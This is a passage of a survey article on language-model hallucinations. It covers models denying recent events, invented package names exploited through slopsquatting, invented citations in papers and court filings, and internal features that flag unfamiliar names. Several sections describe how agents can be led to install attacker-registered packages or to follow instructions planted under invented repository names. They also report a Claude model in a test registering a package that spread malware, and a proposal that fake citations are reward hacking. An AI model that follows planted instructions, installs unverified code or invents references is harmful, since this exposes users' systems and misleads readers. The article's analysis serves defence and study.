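In a smaller test, rewording the prompt also changed a model's rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points. Asking whether a reference is fabricated probably makes models more suspicious, so these models might doubt fewer real papers in ordinary conversation. When Kim and colleagues reminded models of their cutoffs, the models wrongly flagged fewer recent papers, mainly because they abstained more often, which is reasonable when a model could not have seen the paper.

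A model with a search tool can still reject valid citations. In *GhostCite* (2026), Baidu's ERNIE could search online and rejected all 50 invalid citations, but it also rejected 88% of the 50 valid ones.

Models may also deny knowledge they have. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76% of a controlled set of facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of them. Guessing would have scored about 27%, so luck can't explain the whole gap. Two Qwen models did the opposite, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but answering only 36% to 37% correctly. A model's claim that it has never heard of something is therefore weak evidence about what was in its training data.

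The best-known case report, Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, describes an early test of Google's model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Without an internet connection, Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search the web. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports a similar experience, in which the model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI and treated the text as fiction.

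A model may also lack information about its developer's recent products. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5.5 without browsing gave its cutoff as June 2024 and named GPT-4o as the latest OpenAI model it knew of. The technology magazine Stuff puts GPT-5.5's cutoff at 1 December 2025. If both reports are accurate, the model gave a cutoff almost a year and a half too early.

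Outdated answers are a milder form of the problem, since the model leaves out something new but doesn't deny that it exists. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, from the trade site Search Engine World, tested 15 consumer assistants. The 242 missed changes included new prices, chief executives and product generations. In 195 control checks, where nothing had changed, no assistant invented a change.

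Searching the web can prevent both denial and outdated answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 questions about news that the BBC had reported the same day, and the best systems answered more than 90% correctly in multiple-choice form. But a chatbot doesn't always search when it needs to. Columbia Journalism Review reports that ChatGPT answered inconsistently about the US attack on Caracas in January 2026. Two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, so the magazine attributes the inconsistency to how ChatGPT decides when to search.

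## Attackers who register invented package names

Like a false version number, an invented package name makes an installation fail, but only until someone registers it. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first uploads. Slopsquatting, or registering names that models tend to invent, therefore needs no special access. Researchers have shown with harmless packages that mistaken names attract downloads, and someone has published malware under at least one invented name. But there seems to be no first-hand public report of such malware harming anyone.

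### Why a repeated name is worth registering

An attacker has to register an invented name before a model suggests it to a victim, so a name that never recurs is useless to the attacker. Suppose programmers ask a model the same question 10,000 times, and 500 of the answers include an invented package. If all 500 names differ, registering one of them can reach at most one programmer, but if 200 of the answers use the same name, one free registration can reach 200. Models repeat many of the names they invent, and models from different companies sometimes invent the same name, so a single registration could reach users of several products.

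*Typosquatting*, an older attack, relies on typing errors. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, gives the example of crossenv, a malicious package that an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people looking for cross-env. A programmer may spot a typing error by rereading the command, but rereading doesn't help with an invented name because the programmer had no other name in mind to compare it with. npm also blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, but an invented name may not resemble any of them.

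In practice, the two attacks overlap because many of the invented names that Churilov's models shared are nearly identical to real ones. A malicious package with such a name could exploit both typing errors and model errors, so it is rarely clear from the name alone which kind the attacker was targeting.

Attackers can't register every invented name. The security researcher Bar Lanyado found in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that many invented .NET packages began with prefixes the registry reserves, such as Microsoft's. Many invented Go packages pointed to web addresses or accounts that already had owners. Churilov sent an early list of shared names for review. PyPI's security team judged that outsiders could register 41 of the more than 100 Python names, and the security company Socket judged that they could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

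Agents that install packages unattended make the attack more dangerous. If nobody has registered an invented name, the installer reports an error, which alerts the programmer or agent. Once an attacker registers it, the installation succeeds and a simple registry lookup finds the package. A person might still notice that the package is a few days old and has an unknown publisher, but Durnas points out that an agent allowed to install without confirmation removes that chance. Some packages also run code during installation, which can steal passwords and access keys before anyone has read the program.

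### Harmless packages that attracted downloads

Lanyado first described the risk in 2023, while working at the security company Vulcan Cyber. In follow-up research at Lasso Security, published in March 2024, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist on PyPI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but programmers install it through a package called `huggingface_hub`.

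Lanyado uploaded an empty package named huggingface-cli. Automated scanners and mirrors download almost every new package, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads were automated. In three months, huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. Lanyado also found the mistaken install command in the repositories of several large companies. Alibaba included it in the instructions for a research project called GraphTranslator, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

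Other accounts give a lower figure. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. It adds that nobody knows whether they came from generated code, which matters more than the exact total. Someone who knew the tool could easily have guessed that its package had the same name, and someone following Alibaba's instructions would have installed it without consulting a model. The dummy package only helps to discount downloads that any new package would attract. Downloads can also outnumber users, since an automated build can fetch the same package every time it runs.

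The experiment shows that a mistaken name can attract thousands of installations once someone registers it, but not how many of them a model caused.

The attack got its name a year later. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, recalls talking with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025 about how registries' logs of failed requests could be used to find which nonexistent packages people were trying to install. When Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, and "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. Logs of failed requests would be better evidence of real demand than download counts for a single package, but if they were published, attackers could use them to choose which names to register.

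Nesbitt also suggests that attackers could combine slopsquatting with *dependency confusion*. In that attack, someone publishes a package with the same name as a company's private one, and a badly configured installer fetches the public copy. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan reported using it to run code inside more than 35 companies. A name that looks invented to outsiders might match a private package, perhaps because the model's training data included leaked code. Nesbitt called this idea speculative and had seen no documented case of it.

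The clearest case of an invented name spreading came in January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026), who works at the security software company Aikido, describes registering react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. The name combines jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools that update JavaScript code automatically. By the time Eriksen registered it, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run it.

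Eriksen traced all 237 repositories to a single change to one project in October 2025. The change added 47 *agent skills*, which are text files with instructions an AI agent can follow to do a task. A language model had written them, and at least two included instructions to run react-codeshift. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of the project that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The count of 237 therefore measures how far one invention spread, not how often models invent the name.

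The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen says a package nobody wants normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and none afterwards, and concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is reasonable, but a person following the same instructions would have produced the same counts. Eriksen left a safe placeholder under the name and reports that nobody was harmed.

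The story has been exaggerated in retelling. In *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies"), an article on a Taiwanese news site, 張 (2026) reports that 237 repositories automatically downloaded the package within weeks of its registration. According to Eriksen, those repositories already contained the name, and the package had 12 downloads after the first day.

### How often anyone registers an invented name

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five tested models had invented. The next day the list went into a public repository by mistake. Churilov noticed in July, but the list stayed available in the repository's history and an open archive until 7 November. The mistake let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Churilov wrote down which groups to compare and which test to use before checking the registries,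 although the only evidence of that timing is Churilov's own records.

By 7 November, about six months after the leak, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names the models had invented, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. The table shows what Churilov found under those names.

| What someone had registered | Names |
|---|---|
| A package whose files Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| Malware, which npm later removed | 1 |
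| An empty placeholder described as a name reservation | 1 |
| An empty package under a name printed in Churilov's paper | 1 |

The number of malicious registrations could therefore be anywhere from one to 23. The others may belong to researchers, defenders trying to keep names from attackers, or programmers who published something useful. Churilov does not infer intent from a registration. The study also has no comparison group of equally plausible names that models don't invent, so it can't show how many of the 25 someone would have registered anyway.

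The main test compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often they appeared. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5.

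Those limits are wide for such a rare event. In a simpler comparison, without matching, 1 of 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The interval for the difference includes increases of up to 4.2 percentage points, which would make registration almost five times as common among published names as among unpublished ones. Churilov calculates that the study could reliably detect a change only if publication raised the share of names registered from 1% to about 10.5%.

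Also, few people may have seen the list. The archive had 20 downloads, and there was one public outside copy of the repository. The result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a widely read article printed such a list. Someone registered one of the 13 names printed in Churilov's paper, but no one registered any of the 91 that appeared only in the leaked list. That difference could easily be due to chance.

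Among the unpublished names, the median time from the leak to registration was 89 days, and the shortest was 13. A registry check made on the day a model answers would have found none of the 25, but a check made six months later would have counted them as real packages.

### Suggested names that once hosted malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test began. For 13 of them, npm had already replaced the malicious package with a placeholder. The other ten were names of packages that were gone from PyPI but had older records in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages.

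This is stronger evidence of danger than a list of merely plausible names, because someone had published a package under each name and the database recorded it as malicious. But it doesn't show that attackers chose the names by studying models. An attacker might have registered a likely typing error, and a model might later have made the same error. The models might also have learned the names from code or web pages that mentioned the packages while they were available.

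Some of the packages may not have come from criminals either. Security researchers sometimes upload packages that only prove an attack is possible, hoping for a reward from the company concerned. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, estimates that such researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV between October 2024 and January 2025. Those months cover only part of the period in which the 23 packages could have appeared, so the estimate can't be used to calculate exactly how many of them came from researchers.

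Churilov calls names with a malware history natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them. The 13 npm names seem to be less natural targets, because placeholders keep outsiders from registering them. Socket classed a placeholder on Churilov's earlier list as non-exploitable. The ten PyPI names could pose a greater risk, unless PyPI has blocked them.

### Invented repositories and missing names in documentation

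Attackers can also register the names that models invent for code repositories and agent skills. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack "HalluSquatting". In the worst cases, models supplied a wrong name in 85% of attempts to copy a repository and 100% of attempts to install a skill. In the researchers' tests, commercial coding assistants fetched content planted under such names and followed the instructions in it. The tests show that the attack is possible, but they are not evidence that criminals have used it.

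Agents can also install a previously unregistered package without inventing its name. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report on files that companies publish to help AI agents use their websites. Researchers at an Israeli startup checked 6,214 sites and found 120 with a file that pointed to a package or web domain nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names, and within an hour a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of their packages and contacted their server. A few dozen more responses followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved.

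Those records are more direct evidence than Eriksen's download counts that agents install packages from newly registered names. But they don't show whether models can recognise a nonexistent package, because the agents had copied the names from the companies' own instructions. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, copying mistakes and renamed or abandoned packages among the possible causes. Model-written documentation is another, so a model may have invented some of the names. Even then, the later agents were following written instructions, as they did with react-codeshift.

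People have also named nonexistent packages in documentation without help from models. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, in July 2025 and finding that they named a package that had never been published. Such mistakes can let malware reach real machines. Sophos describes an incident, documented by Anthropic, in which a Claude model in a test environment registered a missing package named in a document, and 15 outside systems downloaded the malware in that package.

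### Reports of real victims

Durnas argues that slopsquatting is probably already happening. The main example is unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name resembles that of a real tool, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and npm has since put the name under a security hold. Durnas acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended, so this is not a confirmed case of slopsquatting. A programmer could also shorten the real name from memory, and Durnas notes that some downloads may come from old documentation or from other packages that depend on it.

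Large package or download counts don't show that models suggested the names either. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. It links the campaign to AI hallucinations because the names look plausible, but attackers can make up plausible names themselves. Connecting the campaign to models would require evidence that models had suggested the same names. OpenSourceMalware likewise presents an npm package with 168,000 downloads as a case of attackers exploiting an invented name, but the total alone can't show that anyone downloaded it because of a model's suggestion.

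Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, reports that an AI agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn, and that an attacker had already registered the name with malicious code. The engineer checked the source, saw that the repository was only a few days old, and stopped. This would be a clear example of slopsquatting, but the account is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, nobody installed the package.

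張 groups two other campaigns with slopsquatting, although neither depended on an invented name. In one, which 張 attributes to a North Korean group, attackers published packages with persuasive documentation designed to make models recommend them. A model that recommends such a package has made a dangerous mistake, but it hasn't invented the package, which is already in the registry. In the other campaign, fake recruiters gave programmers coding tests that included malicious packages, one of which, bigmathutils, had more than 10,000 downloads before anyone flagged it.

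## Invented citations in experiments and in published papers

Invented citations can mislead anyone who relies on them, and thousands now appear in published papers. In earlier studies, the rate at which models invented citations ranged from 14% to 95%, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Differences between models and topics explain part of that range. Studies also define an invented citation differently, because a model can get some parts of a citation right and others wrong.

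### Three kinds of bad citation

A citation usually gives a paper's title, authors, journal or conference, and year. Many also include an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or the paper's entry number in PubMed, an index of medical research.

The simplest failure is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. A citation can also point to a real paper but give the wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a citation with a real title and the correct venue. The listed authors were all prominent researchers in the field, but none of them had written the paper. An invented title can also come with a real identifier that links to an unrelated paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe thousands of suspected fabrications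 with this pattern from their earlier audit of biomedical papers. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

A program that only checks whether the identifier works would accept an invented title with a real identifier, and one that only looks up titles would accept a real paper cited with the wrong authors.

The definition of failure can change the reported rate a great deal. In a 2026 experiment, Topaz and colleagues asked models for a missing reference and collected 24,518 responses. The table shows three failure rates for the same responses.

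| What counts as a failure | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| No indexed paper has the title | 55.4% |
| No indexed paper has the title, or no identifier leads to the paper | 67.4% |
| Any error in the title, identifier, journal, year or authors | 83.4% |

The models got every part right in 14.9% of responses and declined to answer in the other 1.7%.

### Filling a gap in a biomedical passage

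For this experiment, the researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. The researchers looked up every title in four indexes and checked possible matches by hand.

The share of responses with a nonexistent paper ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. When a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest always gave the fewest real papers with working identifiers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave such a paper in 2.2% of responses, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick in 36.5%. The five models released in 2026 did better than the full group but still named a nonexistent paper in 35.3% of their responses.

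Claude Opus 4.8 had a low rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were to nonexistent papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time and invented a paper in 13.0% of its responses. If Opus 4.8 had declined exactly when it lacked the reference, it would have gotten the rest right, so its abstentions only partly matched the gaps in its knowledge.

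When models cited real papers, they got the author list wrong more often than any other part of the citation. When a model gave a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the correct first author and invented the coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%. The two models would score about the same on a test that only checked whether the paper exists.

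The task may have been harder than an ordinary request. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may be no real paper that fits the passage. The experiment also did not test whether the real papers supported the text, so an accurate citation could still have been irrelevant.

### Ten models and a control that forbade citations

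Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models without search access for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 citations, which Naser checked against three databases. The reported hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those rates depend heavily on the scoring. Each citation could earn 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and Naser counted it as real if it scored at least 80. A citation with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes. One with the right authors and year but only half the title scores 70 and fails, even though a reader could probably find the paper.

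Most of the citations that narrowly failed were to real papers. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it confirmed that 71 were real. When Naser lowered the pass mark to 65, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to 17.4% overall, and to between 9.3% and 23.8% for individual models.

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers and seldom invent new ones, because only 6% of the failed citations scored below 30. But the score can't distinguish the two. A citation with an invented title scores 60 if the title shares a third of its words with a real paper's title and the authors and year match that paper's. Under Naser's categories, the invented title would count as a corrupted version of the real one.

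The rate was lowest for AI (26.6%) and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), which publishes mainly in subscription journals and has less text online. Requests for recent work produced more failures (74.1%) than requests for foundational work (55.0%). Both are well above the overall rate, possibly because some of the other prompts gave the models a list of papers to choose from. The open-ended prompts also instructed the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed, so a model that was confident about only five could not follow both instructions.

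Naser also ran an "unprompted" control, in which the models explained the same topics. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation, and Naser infers that requests for citations cause the inventions. However, the control's instructions told the models not to cite any papers or authors, so the result shows that models can follow that instruction. It does not show how often they add invented references to an ordinary answer, when the user has neither requested nor forbidden citations.

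Neither experiment explains why a model supplies a reference it can't recall. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that post-training is partly responsible, because a grader who doesn't check citations will reward an invented one as much as a real one. Its pre-registered design compares versions of the same model from successive stages of training. If missing knowledge were the only cause, the rate of invention should depend on how hard a reference is to recall, not on the stage of training.

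### Bibliography entries from models that could search

Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and an easier task. The models received the title and first author of a real paper and had to write its entry in BibTeX, a bibliography format with a labelled field for each part of the citation. Each model wrote entries for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and the researchers graded up to nine fields per entry.

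The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. If errors were spread randomly across fields, only about 23% of the entries would have been perfect, so the errors must cluster in some entries. Most errors were omissions, which affected 10.1% of fields. Invented content appeared in 1.8% of fields, and details from a different paper appeared in 1.0%.

Search probably helped, but these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Topaz and colleagues, because every request here named a real paper. The two studies also scored author names differently. Rao and Callison-Burch's main test required only the first author's surname, which was already in the request, and the models passed it about 91% of the time. When the researchers required every surname, the rate fell to about 80%. Topaz and colleagues used an even stricter test, in which each name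 the model listed had to match in order and by first initial.

Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell the most, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search can't explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search.

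Poor search results for new papers are probably another cause. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Slow indexing of new papers could explain the drop, but memory can't, because the model's knowledge cutoff came before both years.

### Counting invented references in 2.5 million papers

In these experiments, the researchers know which model made each error. But the requests are artificial, and a careful author would check the answers before using them. Audits of published papers measure the errors that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to catch them.

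In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal papers. They checked only for cited titles that match no known work.

A program extracted each title and searched for it in a database built from two scholarly indexes, finding matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and helped correct titles that the program had misread. That left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched for these titles in Google Scholar and called those they still couldn't verify "unmatched".

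Many unmatched references are real works that the databases lack or the software misread. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before 2023, when few authors had access to a language model, as a baseline for ordinary errors. They attributed only the excess over that baseline to models. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references were unmatched before 2023 and 14 are now, they would estimate that models invented four per 1,000. This method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

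By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The increase was steepest from mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August estimate, and the researchers sampled only a tenth of its papers, so the total depends heavily on that sample.

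Zhao and colleagues describe the total as conservative. They do not count real titles with wrong authors, and they accept a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, even when nobody can find the work. But the total could also be too high, because databases have had years to index the works that a 2021 paper cites but only months for the newest works in a 2025 paper. Some of the excess may therefore be real publications. That is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references.

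The invented references were spread over many papers, most of which cited mainly real work. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Authors who let an invented reference through also tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

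To study whom the invented references credit, the researchers used the citing paper's date to estimate the probability that each unmatched reference was invented. Names in the invented references in arXiv papers were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people credited in comparable real references. Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common, though the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

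Invented citations probably favour prominent authors because their names appear more often in training text, so a model filling in an author list is more likely to produce them. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If models suggested many of those references too, their effect on who gets credit extends well beyond invented citations.

Peer review removed few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

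*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' audit with an earlier one by Topaz and colleagues, which also covered about 2.5 million papers, all of them biomedical, but found far fewer fabricated citations. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabrication in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. The 2025 figure is about 0.2% of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with an invented reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection. Topaz and colleagues had to identify each fabrication individually, so they probably left out many doubtful cases that an estimate of the total would include. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both audits found rapid growth.

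### Checking conference papers by hand

A smaller audit avoids some of this uncertainty. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked every paper from the 2021 and 2025 editions of four high-performance computing conferences. Their software flagged any reference without an exact match, usually five to ten per paper, and they investigated each one by hand. If a web search found nothing, they looked at the cited pages of the journal or proceedings.

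They ignored small slips such as misspellings and counted two kinds of "mysterious" citation. The first kind paraphrased a real paper's title but gave the right authors and location. The second kind gave a location that didn't exist or held an unrelated paper, and they could find no similar work. The 2021 proceedings contained neither kind. In 2025, all four conferences had both, with 38 such citations in 13 of the 353 papers.

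The researchers also found 46 citations in 2025, and none in 2021, in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong. Some of these are among the 38, because they counted every author of a nonexistent paper as wrong. But at least eight must refer to real papers and list mostly wrong authors, which an audit of titles alone would miss.

The absence of such errors in 2021 is strong evidence of a change. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had to subtract thousands of ordinary mismatches to detect one. But it doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular citation. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and nobody disclosed using it for citations. One paper cited a real work through a link that ended in a ChatGPT tracking code, although its authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar. Bienz and colleagues point out that invented references can enter databases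 such as Google Scholar, where an author might copy one without using a model at all. An audit therefore can't show which model is responsible, or whether a model invented a reference or an author carelessly copied one that had already been invented.

Bienz and colleagues expect fully invented citations to disappear as models improve, partly because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. That seems too optimistic for models without search, since Topaz and colleagues found that the 2026 models they tested often invented papers. The published record in computing education has not improved yet either: *Testing Our Foundations* reports that verified cases at the SIGCSE conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

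### Invented cases in court filings

Courts also receive filings that cite invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of legal decisions, mostly ones in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a count of 2,334 on 23 November. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says that most involve people representing themselves. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, and Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. The counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. As with papers, some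 of the errors involve real sources. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem widely known, the database records ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

### How citations compare with packages as a test

A package name either exists or it doesn't, so a registry check can't show whether a model that invents one knew anything relevant. The parts of a citation can be marked separately, which makes partial knowledge visible. A model that gives a real title, a working identifier and the correct first author has evidently learned something about the paper. If it then invents the coauthors, its knowledge boundary runs through the middle of a single citation. (Researchers have also examined the inside of a model as it credited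 a paper to the wrong author.)

Some parts of a citation are better evidence of knowledge than others. A model can often correctly guess a year or a field's leading journal, just as it can guess a package's next version number. It would rarely guess the right PubMed number, which has up to eight digits and is unrelated to the paper's subject. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, some models gave real titles with identifiers for unrelated papers. One model paired a study of heart disease and fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. It had apparently learned the title and the usual form of a PubMed number, but not which number belonged to the study.

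Invented titles also seem to recur less often than invented package names. Topaz and colleagues found that the models rarely reproduced the fabrications that had appeared in their passages. In Naser's data, 95.6% of the titles that three or more models gave matched a real paper, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model gave. Part of that agreement may come from the prompts that supplied a list of papers, since models choosing from the same list will often pick the same ones. The rest of the contrast with packages could be due to length, because a ten-word title allows far more plausible combinations than a name of two or three words. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence that a paper exists than that a package does.

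A model's record on packages may not predict its record on citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages per mention among the five models in Churilov's study, but the highest rate of failed citations among the ten in Naser's. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies had few other models in common and Naser's rate includes many real papers cited with faulty details.

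Both tests become less reliable as invented names enter the records researchers check them against. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Bienz and colleagues found that one title they had classed as fully mysterious was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. The upload had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and its date was the submission deadline of the conference whose paper cited it.

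## Signs inside the model that it does not recognise a name

When a model invents a package or a coauthor, its answer doesn't show whether the model had any internal signal that the name was unfamiliar. If it did, developers could train the model to act on that signal; otherwise the model would have to get the information from somewhere else. Researchers have found such a signal in several models, in the numbers a model computes while it reads a name. But the signal tracks how familiar a name is, and an unfamiliar name can still belong to something real.

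### Features and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates at every layer, or stage of computation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses a list of 2,048 numbers for each token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite this list in a more readable form. It converts the 2,048 numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately reconstructs the original from the few nonzero entries. One autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 entries, of which only 50 can be active, or nonzero, for any token. Researchers call each entry a *feature* and work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it. One Qwen feature responds to apologies.

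Each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern of 2,048 numbers that goes into the reconstruction whenever the feature is active. *Steering* means adding a multiple of that pattern to the model's internal numbers while it runs. If the model then behaves differently, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour. Adding a large multiple of almost any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with steering in random directions.

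### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model for facts such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

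They then measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and scored it by the difference. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 75 percentage points. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one responded to familiar names such as LeBron James, and another to unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan", a film called *20 Angry Men* and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

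Steering showed that these features affect what the model does. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they pushed the model along the unknown-name direction, it declined to answer almost every question, whatever the kind of name. When they stopped it from using that direction, it declined much less often. They could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented details when they pushed it along the known-name direction.

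The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had no chat training, but their features still influenced refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining taught the model to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and that chat training connected this distinction to refusing.

The evidence is stronger for refusals than for inventions. Pushing along the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than in the smaller one. The pushes were large, about twice the size of the model's internal state. Without a push, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a real basketball player it had no information about. A moderate push towards "unknown" produced a refusal. A stronger push, still within the range used in the main test, produced a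 description of Barnhorst as a professional soccer player.

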